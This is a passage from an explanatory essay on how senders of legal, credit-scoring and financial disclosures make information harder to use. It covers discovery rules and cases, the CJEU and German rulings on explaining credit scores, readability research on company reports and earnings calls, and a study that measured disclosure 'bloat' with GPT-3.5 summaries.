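Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. The side producing the documents has an incentive to make them hard to use, because they are going to an opponent. Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party either to produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or to organise and label them to match the requests. If nobody has specified a form for electronic information, the party must supply it as it ordinarily maintains it or in a reasonably usable form. It need not produce the same information in more than one form.

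The choice between producing documents in their usual order and producing them in labelled order dates from 1980. The advisory committee that drafted the change quoted an American Bar Association report, according to which it was "apparently not rare" for parties to mix critical documents with others "in the hope of obscuring significance". The rule can be applied without judging a party's motives, because a party that shuffles its files before producing them has departed from its usual order, and the other side can point to the difference.

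In 2006 the committee extended the protection to electronic files and said that it covered inadvertent obstacles as well as deliberate ones. A party may choose a reasonably usable form, but it may not convert information from the form it ordinarily uses into one that is more burdensome for the other side. If it keeps searchable electronic files, it should not remove or significantly degrade that feature.

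The committee had first proposed requiring "an electronically searchable form". It dropped the phrase partly because a party could then have supplied a barely searchable form when better ones "might be available at equal or less cost". That objection is very nearly the cheapest-available-presentation test with *k* set at zero. Under a neighbouring provision, Rule 33(d), a party can answer a written question by handing over records only if working out the answer from them would be about equally burdensome for either side.

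Federal courts have applied these ideas to files that could no longer be searched. When the insurer MetLife sued to cancel a life insurance policy, it generally produced its records as unsearchable PDFs. It called this the "most usable format", according to the court's account in *Metlife Investors USA Insurance Company v. Steven L Lindsey et al* (2018). JD Supra reported that the court ordered MetLife to produce the files in their native format, the one in which it kept them. In *Goodbys Creek v. Arch Insurance* (2008), the defendant had supplied page images. eDiscovery Law's *Court Orders Defendant to Re-Produce Documents Previously Produced as TIFF Images* (2008) describes the three options the court gave the defendant: produce the native files, produce them in another comparably searchable form, or provide software for searching. The court in effect required the defendant to make the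 documents searchable for the plaintiff, but let it choose the least burdensome way to do so.

The largest mismatch came in a fraud case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against the Collins & Aikman Corporation and several individuals, including the company's former chief executive, David Stockman. Stockman made 54 requests for documents, and the SEC replied with millions of documents from its databases. Stockman called this a "document dump", and Scheindlin (2009) ruled on his complaint in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Collins & Aikman Corp*. The SEC argued that Stockman could search the databases as well as it could (Arnold & Porter, 2009).

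But the SEC's side had already done much of the searching and had sorted documents supporting the allegations into 175 file folders. The judge found it "patently inequitable" to make a party search ten million pages for documents its adversary had already identified, as quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Like any Ordinary Litigant, the Government Must Abide by the Federal Rules* (2009). A person who gave each page ten seconds would need almost 28,000 hours, or about fourteen working years. Keyword searches would be much faster but would not reproduce the sorting. The judge ordered the SEC to produce or identify documents organised by Stockman's requests.

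As in the Red Hat dispute, the easier version contained extra information, in this case what the SEC's side had thought important. The SEC argued that the law protected the folders as lawyers' preparation for the case, and the judge had to reject that argument before treating them as a version that Stockman could have. If the SEC had won that argument, it would still have had to give Stockman the documents, but it could have withheld its sorting.

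### When the sender keeps nothing better

The sender's own version is easy to use as a comparison because it already exists, so nobody has to guess whether someone could make it. Supplying it usually means copying it, so *k* hardly matters. The sender's daily use of it is good evidence that it saves work. This evidence is strongest when the sender and receiver want to do the same thing, such as edit a program or search a mailbox. It would be weaker for notes in a private shorthand, which might suit their owner but be useless to everybody else.

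The comparison is much less useful if the sender's own files are disorganised. In *Partners Insight v. Gill* (2024), the plaintiffs wanted the defendants to organise the documents they had produced. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that the defendants had supplied image files with accompanying data that preserved the originals' essential functions. Judge Dudek held that under Rule 34, a party that produces documents as it ordinarily keeps them does not also have to organise them (eDiscovery Today, 2024). By the same reasoning, the shuffled list of licence holders would presumably pass if the sender had never sorted it, however easy the sorting would be.

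Courts can limit how a party uses the usual-order option. In *Parker v. Mentor Corporation*, the court said a party would not be acting in good faith if it handed over everything with an index and wished its opponent luck with the "proverbial haystack". But it also said the requesting party could not insist that every document be matched to a request, since that would make the option meaningless.

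In *Ak-Chin Indian Community v. United States*, a court held that a party that reorganises its documents may lose the right to produce them in their usual order, according to Wharton, Johnson and Betta (2009). The SEC, similarly, had to share the benefit of sorting it had already done. Mondaq (2009) raised the question of how the Collins & Aikman reasoning would apply to a party that had not yet identified the relevant documents. A party that expects such demands might therefore decide that tidy records are a liability. But it would probably need the records for its own business, which limits how disordered it can let them become.

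The 2006 committee recognised "legacy" data, which only superseded computer systems can read, as an extreme case. The sender's ordinary version is of no reasonable use to anyone, including the sender. The committee left whether to convert such data, or produce it at all, to Rule 26(b)(2)(B), under which a court weighs burden and cost. Someone then has to estimate what it would take to make an easier version.

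## Explaining a credit score to the person scored

A company that scores people's creditworthiness may not already have a simpler explanation of a score. It works with a formula and a database, and a rejected customer would learn little from either. American rules on court documents often let a party hand over its records as it keeps them. European data-protection law goes further and requires the company to produce an explanation that the customer can follow.

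According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile-phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the agency gave CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

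An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that decision but declined to, although the agency had supplied nothing new. CK went to Vienna's Administrative Court, where its expert listed what the agency owed her, including the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose at least 25 comparable profiles of other people so that CK could check the answers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, how much of this the law required.

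### What the Court decided

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and gives many of them the right to contest the decision. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the information must amount to an explanation. The agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

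The Court held that merely sending someone a complex formula does not meet this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59 of the judgment). It quoted official guidelines under which companies should find "simple ways" of explaining their reasons (paragraph 60), and added that a complex method does not relieve the company of its duty to explain (paragraph 61). As one possible solution, the Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result (paragraph 62). In its formal answer, the Court repeated the general duty but left out this example (paragraph 66).

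The Court dealt separately with CK's two conflicting results. If the agency had sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed her, she was entitled to see that profile and to learn why the results differed. A message that her credit was very good would have been easy to read, but it would have failed the same-content condition because it described a result that nobody had acted on.

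### A duty to make the explanation

Under the cheapest-available-presentation test, the agency already has the formula and could make the explanation. The kind of explanation the Court suggested may take very little work. An employee can change one entry in a copy of CK's record, run the scoring program again and record the new score. If that told CK everything she was owed, an agency that sent her only the formula would be obfuscating under almost any reasonable *k*.

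The duty the Court imposed goes further than the test, however, because the Court did not set a *k*. The Open Data Directive excuses a public body from disproportionate effort, but a credit agency cannot avoid this duty by pointing out that its method is complicated. The Court seems to have assumed that an intelligible explanation can always be given, which is doubtful for some methods. A neural network with thousands of interacting parts may have no short, accurate description of how it treats everyone, even if its owner can easily work out what would have changed the result for one customer.

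A defender of the Court could reply that the agency chose the method. Suppose an agency could have used a formula with a dozen factors, but picked one with 2,000 that predicts defaults no better. The agency then created the difficulty of explaining the larger formula, and the test should include the options it had when it chose. The same reasoning applied earlier to a programmer who deletes the only readable copy of some code. The reply is weaker if the larger formula predicts much better, since giving it up would mean refusing more people who would have repaid.

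### Two formulas behind one explanation

A what-if explanation is easier than a formula partly because it says less. A miniature scoring formula, invented for illustration, makes the loss visible. Every applicant starts with 70 points, and the agency then makes these adjustments:

- it subtracts 5 points for each credit card;
- it subtracts 12 points if the applicant lives in a postcode on the agency's list;
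- it adds 2 points for each year of credit history, up to ten years.

The pass mark is 60. An applicant with three cards, a listed postcode and four years of history scores 70 − 15 − 12 + 8 = 51, and fails.

The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with two fewer cards, since her score would then have been 61. Suppose a second agency ignores postcodes and starts everyone at 58. It would also give her 51 points, and 61 with two fewer cards. Both agencies could send her the same explanation, so she can't tell from it whether her address counted against her.

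Whether this breaks the same-content condition depends on what the agency owed her. The sentence about credit cards may be all she needs to pass next time, but it leaves out the one fact she needs to argue that judging people by their postcode is unfair. The Court tied the explanation to the right to contest the decision, which suggests that the agency owed her more than advice about passing.

Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, object that the agency can choose whichever example makes it look best. In the miniature formula, an unlisted postcode would have raised the applicant's score to 63, and five more years of credit history would have raised it to 61. All three what-ifs are true, but she may blame her own habits if shown the one about credit cards and complain if shown the one about postcodes. Without access to the model, neither she nor an outside observer can easily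 tell that the agency chose the example to suit itself.

A court could reduce this freedom by requiring the agency to state what the score would have been without each piece of data. In the miniature example, the agency would have to tell the applicant that her score would have been 66 without the cards, 63 without the postcode and 43 without the credit history, so it could no longer hide the postcode.

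Even a complete list can mislead when facts overlap. Suppose the agency subtracts 12 points from anyone who lives in certain postcodes, has moved house in the past year, or both. If both facts apply to an applicant, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both would look harmless on the list even though together they lower the score by 12 points. Someone who could read the formula would see the problem immediately.

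### A plain explanation on top of a technical one

The Court rejected a right to the formula because consumers could not follow it. Langenbucher and Bauer also object that the Court overlooked professionals who could audit the formula and help people sue. Experts can use mathematical methods to condense a complicated model into something that consumers, or at least specialists, can understand, but they need access to the model first.

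The objection is sound for CK's own expert, but the Court held only that a formula alone was insufficient. It did not prohibit anyone from supplying one. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the judges before they ruled, explicitly accepted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company could volunteer technical details such as the algorithm, provided that it also gave the person an explanation she could understand.

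That points towards layered disclosure, in which the sender gives everybody a plain explanation and gives the technical material to those who can use it. The rejected applicant would read half a page about her cards, postcode and credit history. An expert would receive the formula and the applicant's values, and could check whether the half-page was accurate and whether it left out anything important. Together they would keep all the content, and nobody would have to read the formula to learn roughly why the agency had marked them down. The agency already has the formula, so supplying the technical material would take almost no work.

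Agencies will object that the lower layer reveals a trade secret. This concern differs from Red Hat's wish to keep customers, because a rival could copy a scoring formula even if every applicant understood it. Confidential access removes much of that danger. The Court held that if an agency regards information it owes the person as a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR also gives authorities a general power to obtain the information they need for their work.

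Langenbucher and Bauer would go further and have a neutral body, probably a public one, inspect the model directly and produce standardised explanations on request. The agency would no longer pick the examples. Hardly anyone would hire a statistician over a €10 phone contract, so it would also be a better use of expert time to inspect a formula once for everyone it had scored.

Layering works only if somebody reads the lower layer. Otherwise, an agency could mention the credit cards in the half-page and the postcode only in a technical appendix, and truthfully say that it had disclosed both. Richard de la Tour wanted the person scored to be able to verify that the stated method led to the result. The Court required an account of the method actually applied, but its answer does not include his requirement that she be able to check it. Authorities and courts will therefore probably have to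 do the checking, and they may not have time.

### SCHUFA's pluses and minuses

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the CJEU's ruling to the German credit agency SCHUFA in four judgments on 21 October 2026. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), one claimant had received a letter with a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months. Each score came with a probability that he would meet his obligations and a rating, in pluses or minuses, for each type of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history. The probabilities for enquiries from a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and the letter did not explain why they differed.

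The table was short and contained no formula, but the judges held that it would not be enough where the duty to explain applies. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind its ratings and how it weighs the types of data against one another. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as the widely differing scores. It would not have to disclose a complex formula or describe each step of the calculation. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges also rejected the general claim that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm.

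This gives consumers more than some readers of the CJEU's judgment had expected. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary from the week after that judgment, concluded that consumers still had no direct right to learn how agencies weighted their data. An agency that must explain its weights would have to disclose a 12-point deduction for a postcode.

SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, which had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the claimants. The Federal Court held that SCHUFA owes this explanation only if a company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Claimants rarely know how a bank decides, so the Federal Court made such reliance easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a score and an adverse decision followed soon after,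 courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court had also insisted on a concrete decision, overturning a ruling that rested on the mere possibility that a score affected somebody (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, criticises the German judgments because people can look inside the method only after they have missed out on a loan or a flat because of it. Someone who is only curious about the method now has little legal leverage. But under the test, an agency's earlier letters could still count as obfuscation, since a receiver may have good reason to expect information that no court would order the agency to disclose.

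The requirement also affects the "base score" that SCHUFA shows consumers. SCHUFA maintains that it calculates this number only to inform the consumer and never sends it to lenders. If the Dresden court accepts that, SCHUFA does not have to explain how it calculates the base score. As in CK's case, the number that is easiest for the consumer to get would then not be the one that affected the decision.

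In spring 2026, SCHUFA began introducing a new score based on twelve criteria. According to PwC Legal's *Financial Services*, SCHUFA simplified the score so that consumers could understand it. Hubrig calls the criteria only supposedly transparent. Because SCHUFA changed the score instead of explaining the old one more simply, a person whose loan fell through in 2023 can learn nothing from the new score about that refusal. For later applicants, though, a simpler method might remove difficulties that rewording the old explanation could not.

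### When the choice itself is complicated

Some scholars doubt that simpler explanations help people much. Omri Ben-Shahar reviews Wagner's book *Incomprehensible!* in *The Elusive Pursuit of Comprehensibility*, published in The Regulatory Review, and agrees that people cannot understand or use most of the disclosures that laws require. Wagner blames the incentives of senders such as banks, sellers and hospitals, which can benefit from long documents that protect them from liability and hide unflattering facts. The book's remedy is to make senders communicate so that a typical member of their audience will understand.

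Ben-Shahar thinks this gets the cause wrong. Loans, medical treatments and warranties are hard to choose between because so many things affect the choice. A lender who leaves some of them out may omit something the borrower needs, and one who includes them all may overwhelm the borrower. Decades of work on loan disclosures produced the annual percentage rate, a single number, and people still borrow badly. Nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades are easy to understand, but Ben-Shahar says they have not improved the decisions they were meant to inform. Some labels pass comprehension tests in the laboratory and then fail in real markets. Ben-Shahar would prefer regulators to rely less on disclosure.

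The best reply is that bad decisions are poor evidence about whether a sender could have been clearer. A borrower can fully understand an interest rate and still take a loan they can't afford, while some receivers in the laboratory game failed to understand a hard presentation even though the underlying choice was trivial. Complicated choices and self-serving senders can both lead to mistakes, and evidence of one does not rule out the other.

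Ben-Shahar asks how eBay could make its licence terms clearer, and quotes a clause in which users grant the company a "non-exclusive, worldwide, perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free, sublicensable (through multiple tiers)" right. A plainer version might read: "We may use your material anywhere, for ever, in any way that you could, without paying you. We may let others do the same, and they may pass that permission on. You cannot withdraw it, but you can still give the same permission to other people." A lawyer might want to adjust the wording, but this version keeps every term in the list and took a few minutes to write. It does not tell a seller whether the bargain is a good one, so it doesn't answer Ben-Shahar's scepticism on that point.

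Ben-Shahar's argument also has less force against explanations like the one CK wanted. She needed to find out whether the agency had used a wrong fact about her or a factor she could object to, rather than compare every phone contract in Austria. She could have learned that from a page listing the factors and their weights. His point about labels that work only in the laboratory still matters for measuring *r*, because an agency that wants to know whether its page saves people effort would have to test it on people who have just had an application refused.

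## Company reports and earnings calls

A court can order a company or a credit agency to reveal what else is in its files, but shareholders usually have only the published annual report and must estimate how much simpler it could have been. Accounting researchers have tried to make that estimate for tens of thousands of reports, mostly by counting words and syllables.

### The Fog index

Their usual tool is the Fog index, a formula by Robert Gunning that scores how hard a text is to read:

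Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

A complex word has three or more syllables. The score is meant to equal the years of schooling an average reader needs to understand the text in one reading. On the usual scale, a score of 12 to 14 is ideal and 18 or above is unreadable.

Take this invented sentence from a company report:

"We made a loss in March because a storm shut our main plant for nine days and forced us to buy steel from a competitor at twice the usual price."

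It has 32 words. Eight of them are complex (necessitated, suspension, operations, principal, facility, acquisition, competitor and customary), which is 25 percent. The Fog index is 0.4 × (32 + 25) = 22.8. The company could have written:

"We made a loss in March. A storm shut our main plant for nine days, so we had to buy steel from a rival at twice the normal price."

The easier version has 29 words in two sentences, or 14.5 per sentence, and no complex words, so the score drops to 5.8. It took about a minute to write and leaves nothing out, so the first passage would be obfuscating for any reader it slowed down enough.

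The Fog index is a crude measure of how hard it is to extract information from a report. It counts "company" and "employee" as complex words but not "swap" and "hedge", which give most people more trouble. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, argued that one of the formula's two components is misspecified for financial texts and the other is hard to measure, and proposed using file size instead. Neither measure accounts for the order in which information appears. Shuffling the 1,000 licence holders would not change the Fog score, and neither would moving a company's worst news from page 2 to page 90.

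### Li's finding and Bloomfield's reply

*Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008) brought the Fog index into wide use in accounting. Li found that companies with lower earnings filed longer annual reports with higher Fog scores. A draft of the article, Li (2006), covers 55,719 reports filed in the United States between 1994 and 2004, with tables and headings removed. The average score was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of *Wall Street Journal* editorials, and the median report had about 23,000 words.

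The link with poor earnings was statistically clear but tiny. After Li controlled for factors such as company size, age and volatility, loss-making companies scored 0.16 points higher than profitable ones. That is equivalent to adding four words to every ten sentences, which nobody could detect by reading two reports side by side.

Li's second, more substantial result concerned *earnings persistence*, the extent to which this year's profit carries over to the next. Suppose that an extra $10 of profit this year normally goes with an extra $7 next year, a persistence of 0.70. Among profitable companies, persistence was about 0.05 lower for a fairly foggy report (a Fog of 20.16) than for a fairly readable one (18.44), so the extra $10 would go with only $6.50. Li suggested that managers might be choosing hard language to hide that their profits were less likely to last.

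Robert Bloomfield's reply in the same issue of the journal, *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"* (2008), weighs several explanations for the results. One, as summarised in Efretuei and Hussainey's *The Fog index in accounting research* (2023), is that bad news may be harder to describe. A company whose sales rose by a tenth may need one sentence to say so. If sales fell, even the shortest honest account may be longer, because the company may have to explain which factories it will close, how far it has written down their value, and whether its banks will still lend to it.

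Li had already conceded in the draft that poor or short-lived earnings might be inherently harder to present, and tried to address this. If managers were hiding something, the pattern should be stronger where they had more to gain, and it was stronger at companies whose executives held more unexercised stock options. The persistence result also held when Li excluded companies with unusual one-off items in their accounts, which removes some of the cases where a profit needs a complicated explanation. Li also looked for the verbal habits of liars, with mixed results. Struggling companies used more self-references and more words such as "except" and "but", which the psychological research Li relied on associates with telling the truth.

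The stock-option result is the best of this evidence, but executives with many options may also run companies that are harder to describe. If managers were writing obscurely to mislead the market, they seem to have had little success. Li found no relation between a report's readability and the company's stock returns over the next four years, and called the benefit to managers a puzzle.

In 1998 the SEC adopted rules requiring plain English in prospectuses, the documents that companies issue when they sell shares. The draft shows that the median Fog score of annual reports fell in the years just after 1999, mostly in the section where managers discuss the year's results. American business probably did not become simpler just then, so some companies had presumably been able to write more plainly all along. After 2002 the scores rose past their old level. That might reflect new habits or new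 legal requirements, and the scores alone cannot show which.

Later work weakened Bloomfield's explanation but did not rule it out. In *Earnings management and annual report readability*, Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017) studied companies that had probably adjusted their accounts to beat the previous year's earnings. Their managers' discussions were more complex than usual even though the companies were reporting an improvement, so bad news cannot be the whole reason for hard language. Adjusted accounts may be difficult to describe in plain words, but a manager who made the accounts complicated to beat a target created that difficulty, much like the programmer who deleted the readable copy of some code.

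### Splitting a manager's language in two

To tell obfuscation from necessary complexity, researchers needed to estimate how complex a company's language had to be. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, did this using earnings calls, the telephone conferences that many listed companies hold each quarter. Managers read out a prepared presentation and then answer questions from security analysts, who study the company professionally. The analysts discuss the same business on the same day, and Bushee and colleagues reasoned that analysts have no motive to obscure it, so their language might show how much complexity the subject requires.

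The method has three steps. The researchers first compute separate Fog scores for the managers' presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' questions. They then estimate this equation across all the calls:

Fog(Manager) = β₀ + β₁ × Fog(Analyst) + Σ βᵢ × (business complexity variable *i*) + *e*

The business variables include the company's size, debt, research spending, acquisitions, cash flow volatility and any restructuring charges. Finally, they split each manager's score into the *information component*, which the equation predicts, and the *obfuscation component*, which is the remainder, *e*.

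For example, suppose the estimated equation is 9 + 0.3 × Fog(Analyst), plus 1.5 points for a company with heavy research spending (these figures are invented).

| Company | Analysts' Fog | Predicted Fog of manager | Actual Fog of manager | Obfuscation component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug developer | 14 | 14.7 | 15 | +0.3 |
| Furniture maker | 10 | 12.0 | 15 | +3.0 |
| Shoe retailer | 10 | 12.0 | 11 | −1.0 |

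The first two managers speak equally complex English, but the furniture maker's manager has much less excuse for it. The retailer's manager speaks more plainly than one would expect for that business.

Bushee and colleagues checked whether the two components meant anything by comparing them with how easily investors could trade the company's shares. If some traders know much more than others, the rest become wary, and each trade moves the price further. The researchers used a standard measure of illiquidity based on this idea. Under this measure, a share that moves 1 percent on $1 million of trading is less liquid than one that moves 1 percent on $10 million.

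*Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* sampled 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011, according to a digest of the study (Arnold, 2018). The obfuscation component of linguistic complexity was associated with lower liquidity, by as much as 12 percent at median values, and the information component was associated with higher liquidity. The language of poorly performing companies generally mixed the two.

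The undivided scores would have misled anyone who treated complexity as a sign of obfuscation. Complex presentations were associated with more unequal information among investors, but complex answers to questions were associated with less inequality. Once Bushee and colleagues split the scores, each component had a consistent relationship with this inequality in both halves of the call. The results also held when the researchers compared calls by the same manager, and they passed placebo tests that used randomly chosen days or the language of a different company's call.

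### Whether analysts' language is a fair benchmark

Bushee and colleagues argue that errors in the split would have made their result harder to find. Any obfuscation that leaked into the information component would have pulled the two results towards each other, yet they had opposite signs. This is a good reason to think that the split captures something real, but it is weaker evidence that the analysts' language reveals the necessary complexity.

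Managers can influence the benchmark. A follow-up study, *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity* (Huang and Bushee, 2019), assumes that managers who want to inform engage with analysts and encourage complex questions, while managers who want to hide something do not. That may well be true, but it would mean that managers partly shape the analysts' language. A manager who coined a confusing measure of profit could get every analyst on the call to repeat it, and the equation would count the jargon as information.

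Analysts do not always speak as plainly as they could either, because they depend on managers for answers. According to Chicago Booth, the researcher Suslava found that analysts soften their questions with euphemisms because blunt ones might provoke an unpleasant reaction. If politeness lengthens their sentences, the benchmark based on their language will be too high, and some obfuscation by managers will be mistaken for necessary complexity.

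The equation can also make the opposite error and count innocent complexity as obfuscation, because the obfuscation component contains everything the equation leaves out. Brochet, Naranjo and Yu (2012), in *Causes and consequences of linguistic complexity in non-U.S. firm conference calls*, found that language on foreign companies' calls was more complex when the language barrier in their home country was higher. A Finnish finance director who struggles with English syntax may speak in complex sentences without hiding anything. *Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) draws attention to companies whose accounts are hard to compare with those of their competitors. Their managers may have to explain aloud what the figures do not make clear, and the equation does not include comparability.

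The method also cannot measure the overall level of obfuscation, because the residuals in a regression average zero by construction. If every manager added two points of unnecessary complexity next year, the constant β₀ would rise by two and each company's obfuscation component would stay the same. If every manager spoke as plainly as the business allowed, some would still have a positive component because of ordinary variation. The component ranks calls against one another, so it can suggest which managers deserve a closer look, but it cannot prove that any of them obfuscated.

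Huang and Bushee provide some further evidence that the ranking is useful. In almost 30,000 calls from 2006 to 2016, a larger obfuscation component preceded lower earnings growth the following year, and a larger information component preceded higher growth. The comparison was within companies, so managers who always speak clumsily are unlikely to explain the results. Analysts lowered or raised their forecasts accordingly. Share prices fell around the time of calls with more obfuscation, but did not rise in response to the information component until after the call.

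Bloomfield's objection can be raised here too. A manager who expects a bad year may find the outlook hard to explain, and the equation would count the extra difficulty as obfuscation. Controlling for the latest earnings news and the tone of the call reduces this problem, but these controls cannot measure how hard a particular forecast was to explain plainly.

The gap is even wider for the cheapest-available-presentation test. An analyst's question is not an easier version of the manager's answer, because the two have different content. The benchmark also assumes an expert audience, and the language an analyst uses every day may be far harder than a pensioner needs.

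### Sentences with figures in them

Almost all the readability studies ignore the numbers, which seems odd in research on accounts. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, counted them. They began with *Wall Street Journal* articles that were not mainly about company earnings, so that no manager had anything to hide. Articles with more numbers used simpler words, and the pattern held even for single sentences. They found the same association in managers' discussions in annual reports from 1994 to 2017, and in an older set of quarterly reports.

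Siano and Wysocki found that the prevalence of numbers largely accounted for Li's link between readability and profit. It also accounted for much of another well-known link, between readability and how many analysts follow a company.

The reason may be mundane. A writer who can say "sales fell 12 percent to $40 million" doesn't need a phrase like "a significant deterioration in revenue performance". If profitable companies use more figures, their text will score better on the Fog index even when nobody was trying to make it readable.

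Loss-making companies may give fewer figures because they have fewer firm ones to report, as when a lawsuit has no settled cost. That would clear them of obfuscation. Or their managers may have the figures and prefer vague phrases, which would make matters worse for them. Siano and Wysocki leave open whether numbers themselves make language simpler or whether managers' aims shape both. If managers did leave figures out, the vague report would have less content than a precise one, and the complaint against the company would be that it withheld information. A Fog score cannot show whether a report has that problem or is just badly worded.

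### When good news is complicated too

Suppose researchers could measure needless complexity perfectly. It still might not reveal who has bad news, as two economic models show for different reasons.

In the model by Aghamolla and Smith, a manager must disclose news and can choose among three kinds of report. A *simple* report is clear to every investor but imprecise. A *complex informative* report is more precise, but only sophisticated investors can understand it. An *obfuscated* report is complex and tells even sophisticated investors rather little. Every investor can see whether a report is complex, but only sophisticated investors can tell whether a complex report is informative or obfuscated.

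A complex report can convey more news than a simple one if enough investors understand it. Suppose a simple report conveys half of the news to everybody, while a complex informative one conveys all of it to sophisticated investors and nothing to the others. If 60 percent of investors are sophisticated, the complex report conveys 60 percent of the news on average and the simple one 50 percent. A manager with excellent news wants the strongest reaction and so picks the complex informative report. A manager with terrible news wants the weakest reaction and obfuscates. Managers with middling news write simply, so reports are complex when the news is either very good or very bad.

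A manager with moderately bad news could also obfuscate, but sophisticated investors would recognise this, assume the worst and mark the company down. A simple report avoids that suspicion.

The model allows two kinds of outcome. The first is always possible. In it, simple reports tend to carry moderately bad news, and share prices on average rise after complex reports and fall after simple ones. The second is possible only if the simple report conveys nearly as much as the complex informative one. In that case, simple reports carry moderately good news and prices fall after complex ones. An investor who sold shares whenever a report was hard to read would do well in the second case but badly in the first.

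Aghamolla and Smith also looked for the pattern in quarterly data from 1994 to 2019. They sorted companies' earnings announcements into ten groups by the stock market's reaction, and the groups at both ends had more complex reports than those in the middle. The pattern was clearer for companies with many institutional investors, as the model predicts. But the differences were very small. The ten groups' average scores on the Fog index were within about a fifth of a point of one another.

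Under the test, the manager with excellent news who sends the complex, informative report instead of the simple one is not obfuscating, because the simple report omits part of the content. But in the model, a manager can send only one report. If a real company could easily have layered its disclosure and chose not to, ordinary investors could reasonably complain even when the news was good.

In *Complicating to Persuade?*, Perez-Richet and Prady (2012) model a sender who wants approval for a product, as a bank does when it asks an agency to rate a new security. Only the sender knows whether the product is good or bad. A good product has a natural level of complexity, and making its description simpler or more complex than that takes extra effort. The receiver sees how complex the description is, decides how thoroughly to study it, and then approves or rejects the product.

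A bad sender copies the good sender, because a different-looking description would reveal that it is bad. Both types therefore choose the same level of complexity, and the receiver learns nothing from that level.

The good sender's choice depends on which way the receiver leans. Suppose 80 percent of products are good, and the receiver loses 100 by approving a bad one and 50 by rejecting a good one. She would lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average by approving everything and 0.8 × 50 = 40 by rejecting everything, so she leans towards approval. If she understood nothing, she would approve every product, and the good sender would be certain to pass. If she understood partially, she would reject products that looked doubtful, including some good ones, so the good sender may prefer to make the description harder to understand than necessary. This works only if the receiver can't reach a near-perfect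 understanding, because a receiver who understood everything would never reject a good product.

If only 30 percent of products were good, the receiver would lose 70 by approving blindly and 15 by rejecting blindly. The receiver would therefore lean towards rejection, and a sender with a good product would do better to simplify.

The inflated description of a good product is plainly obfuscating if it takes up enough of the receiver's time. The simpler version at the natural level has the same content and would have taken the sender less effort, so the sender fails the test even with *k* at zero. Yet the chance that a product with a complicated description is bad is still 20 percent, the same as before the receiver saw the description. Someone who rejected products because their descriptions were complicated would reject four good ones for each bad one.

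In the laboratory game, by contrast, senders wrote long reports mostly when their numbers were low, so needless difficulty was decent evidence of bad news. But those senders did not risk rejection by a receiver who had half understood them. The test can show that a sender made a report needlessly hard to understand, but in a market like the one Perez-Richet and Prady describe, that would not be evidence of bad news.

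### ChatGPT as the plain writer

All of these studies infer an easier version without producing one. Large language models made it possible to write one for thousands of reports. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, took a random fifth of American managers' discussions and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, summarise each one without any limit on length. They defined *bloat* as the share of the original's length that disappeared:

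Bloat = (length of original − length of summary) / length of original

A 20,000-word discussion with a 5,000-word summary would have a bloat of 0.75. On average, summaries were about a quarter of the original length for managers' discussions and about 30 percent for calls.

Disney's call of November 2022 had the highest bloat of any Disney call in the study. The chief executive, who lost his job two weeks later, talked about the company's coming centenary and a family trip to Disneyland. The model's summary left out the trip and kept the streaming business's losses. Kim and colleagues had the model summarise each Disney call 50 times, and the summaries of any one call hardly varied in length.

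Bloat was higher when companies made losses and when share prices fell on the news. Share prices also reflected information less efficiently when disclosures were more bloated. The paper presented these results as support for Li. Its public listing has marked it withdrawn since October 2025, so these figures are part of the idea's history and should not carry much weight as findings.

The design had problems that do not depend on the figures. Any summary omits things, as the what-if explanations of credit scores did. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the original is at least as good as the summary for an investor with unlimited capacity to process information. By that standard, a summary can easily fail the same-content condition. Yet Chicago Booth's *The Equation* described the result to a general audience as disclosures "bloated by about 70 percent", which suggests that readers could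 do without 70 percent of the words.

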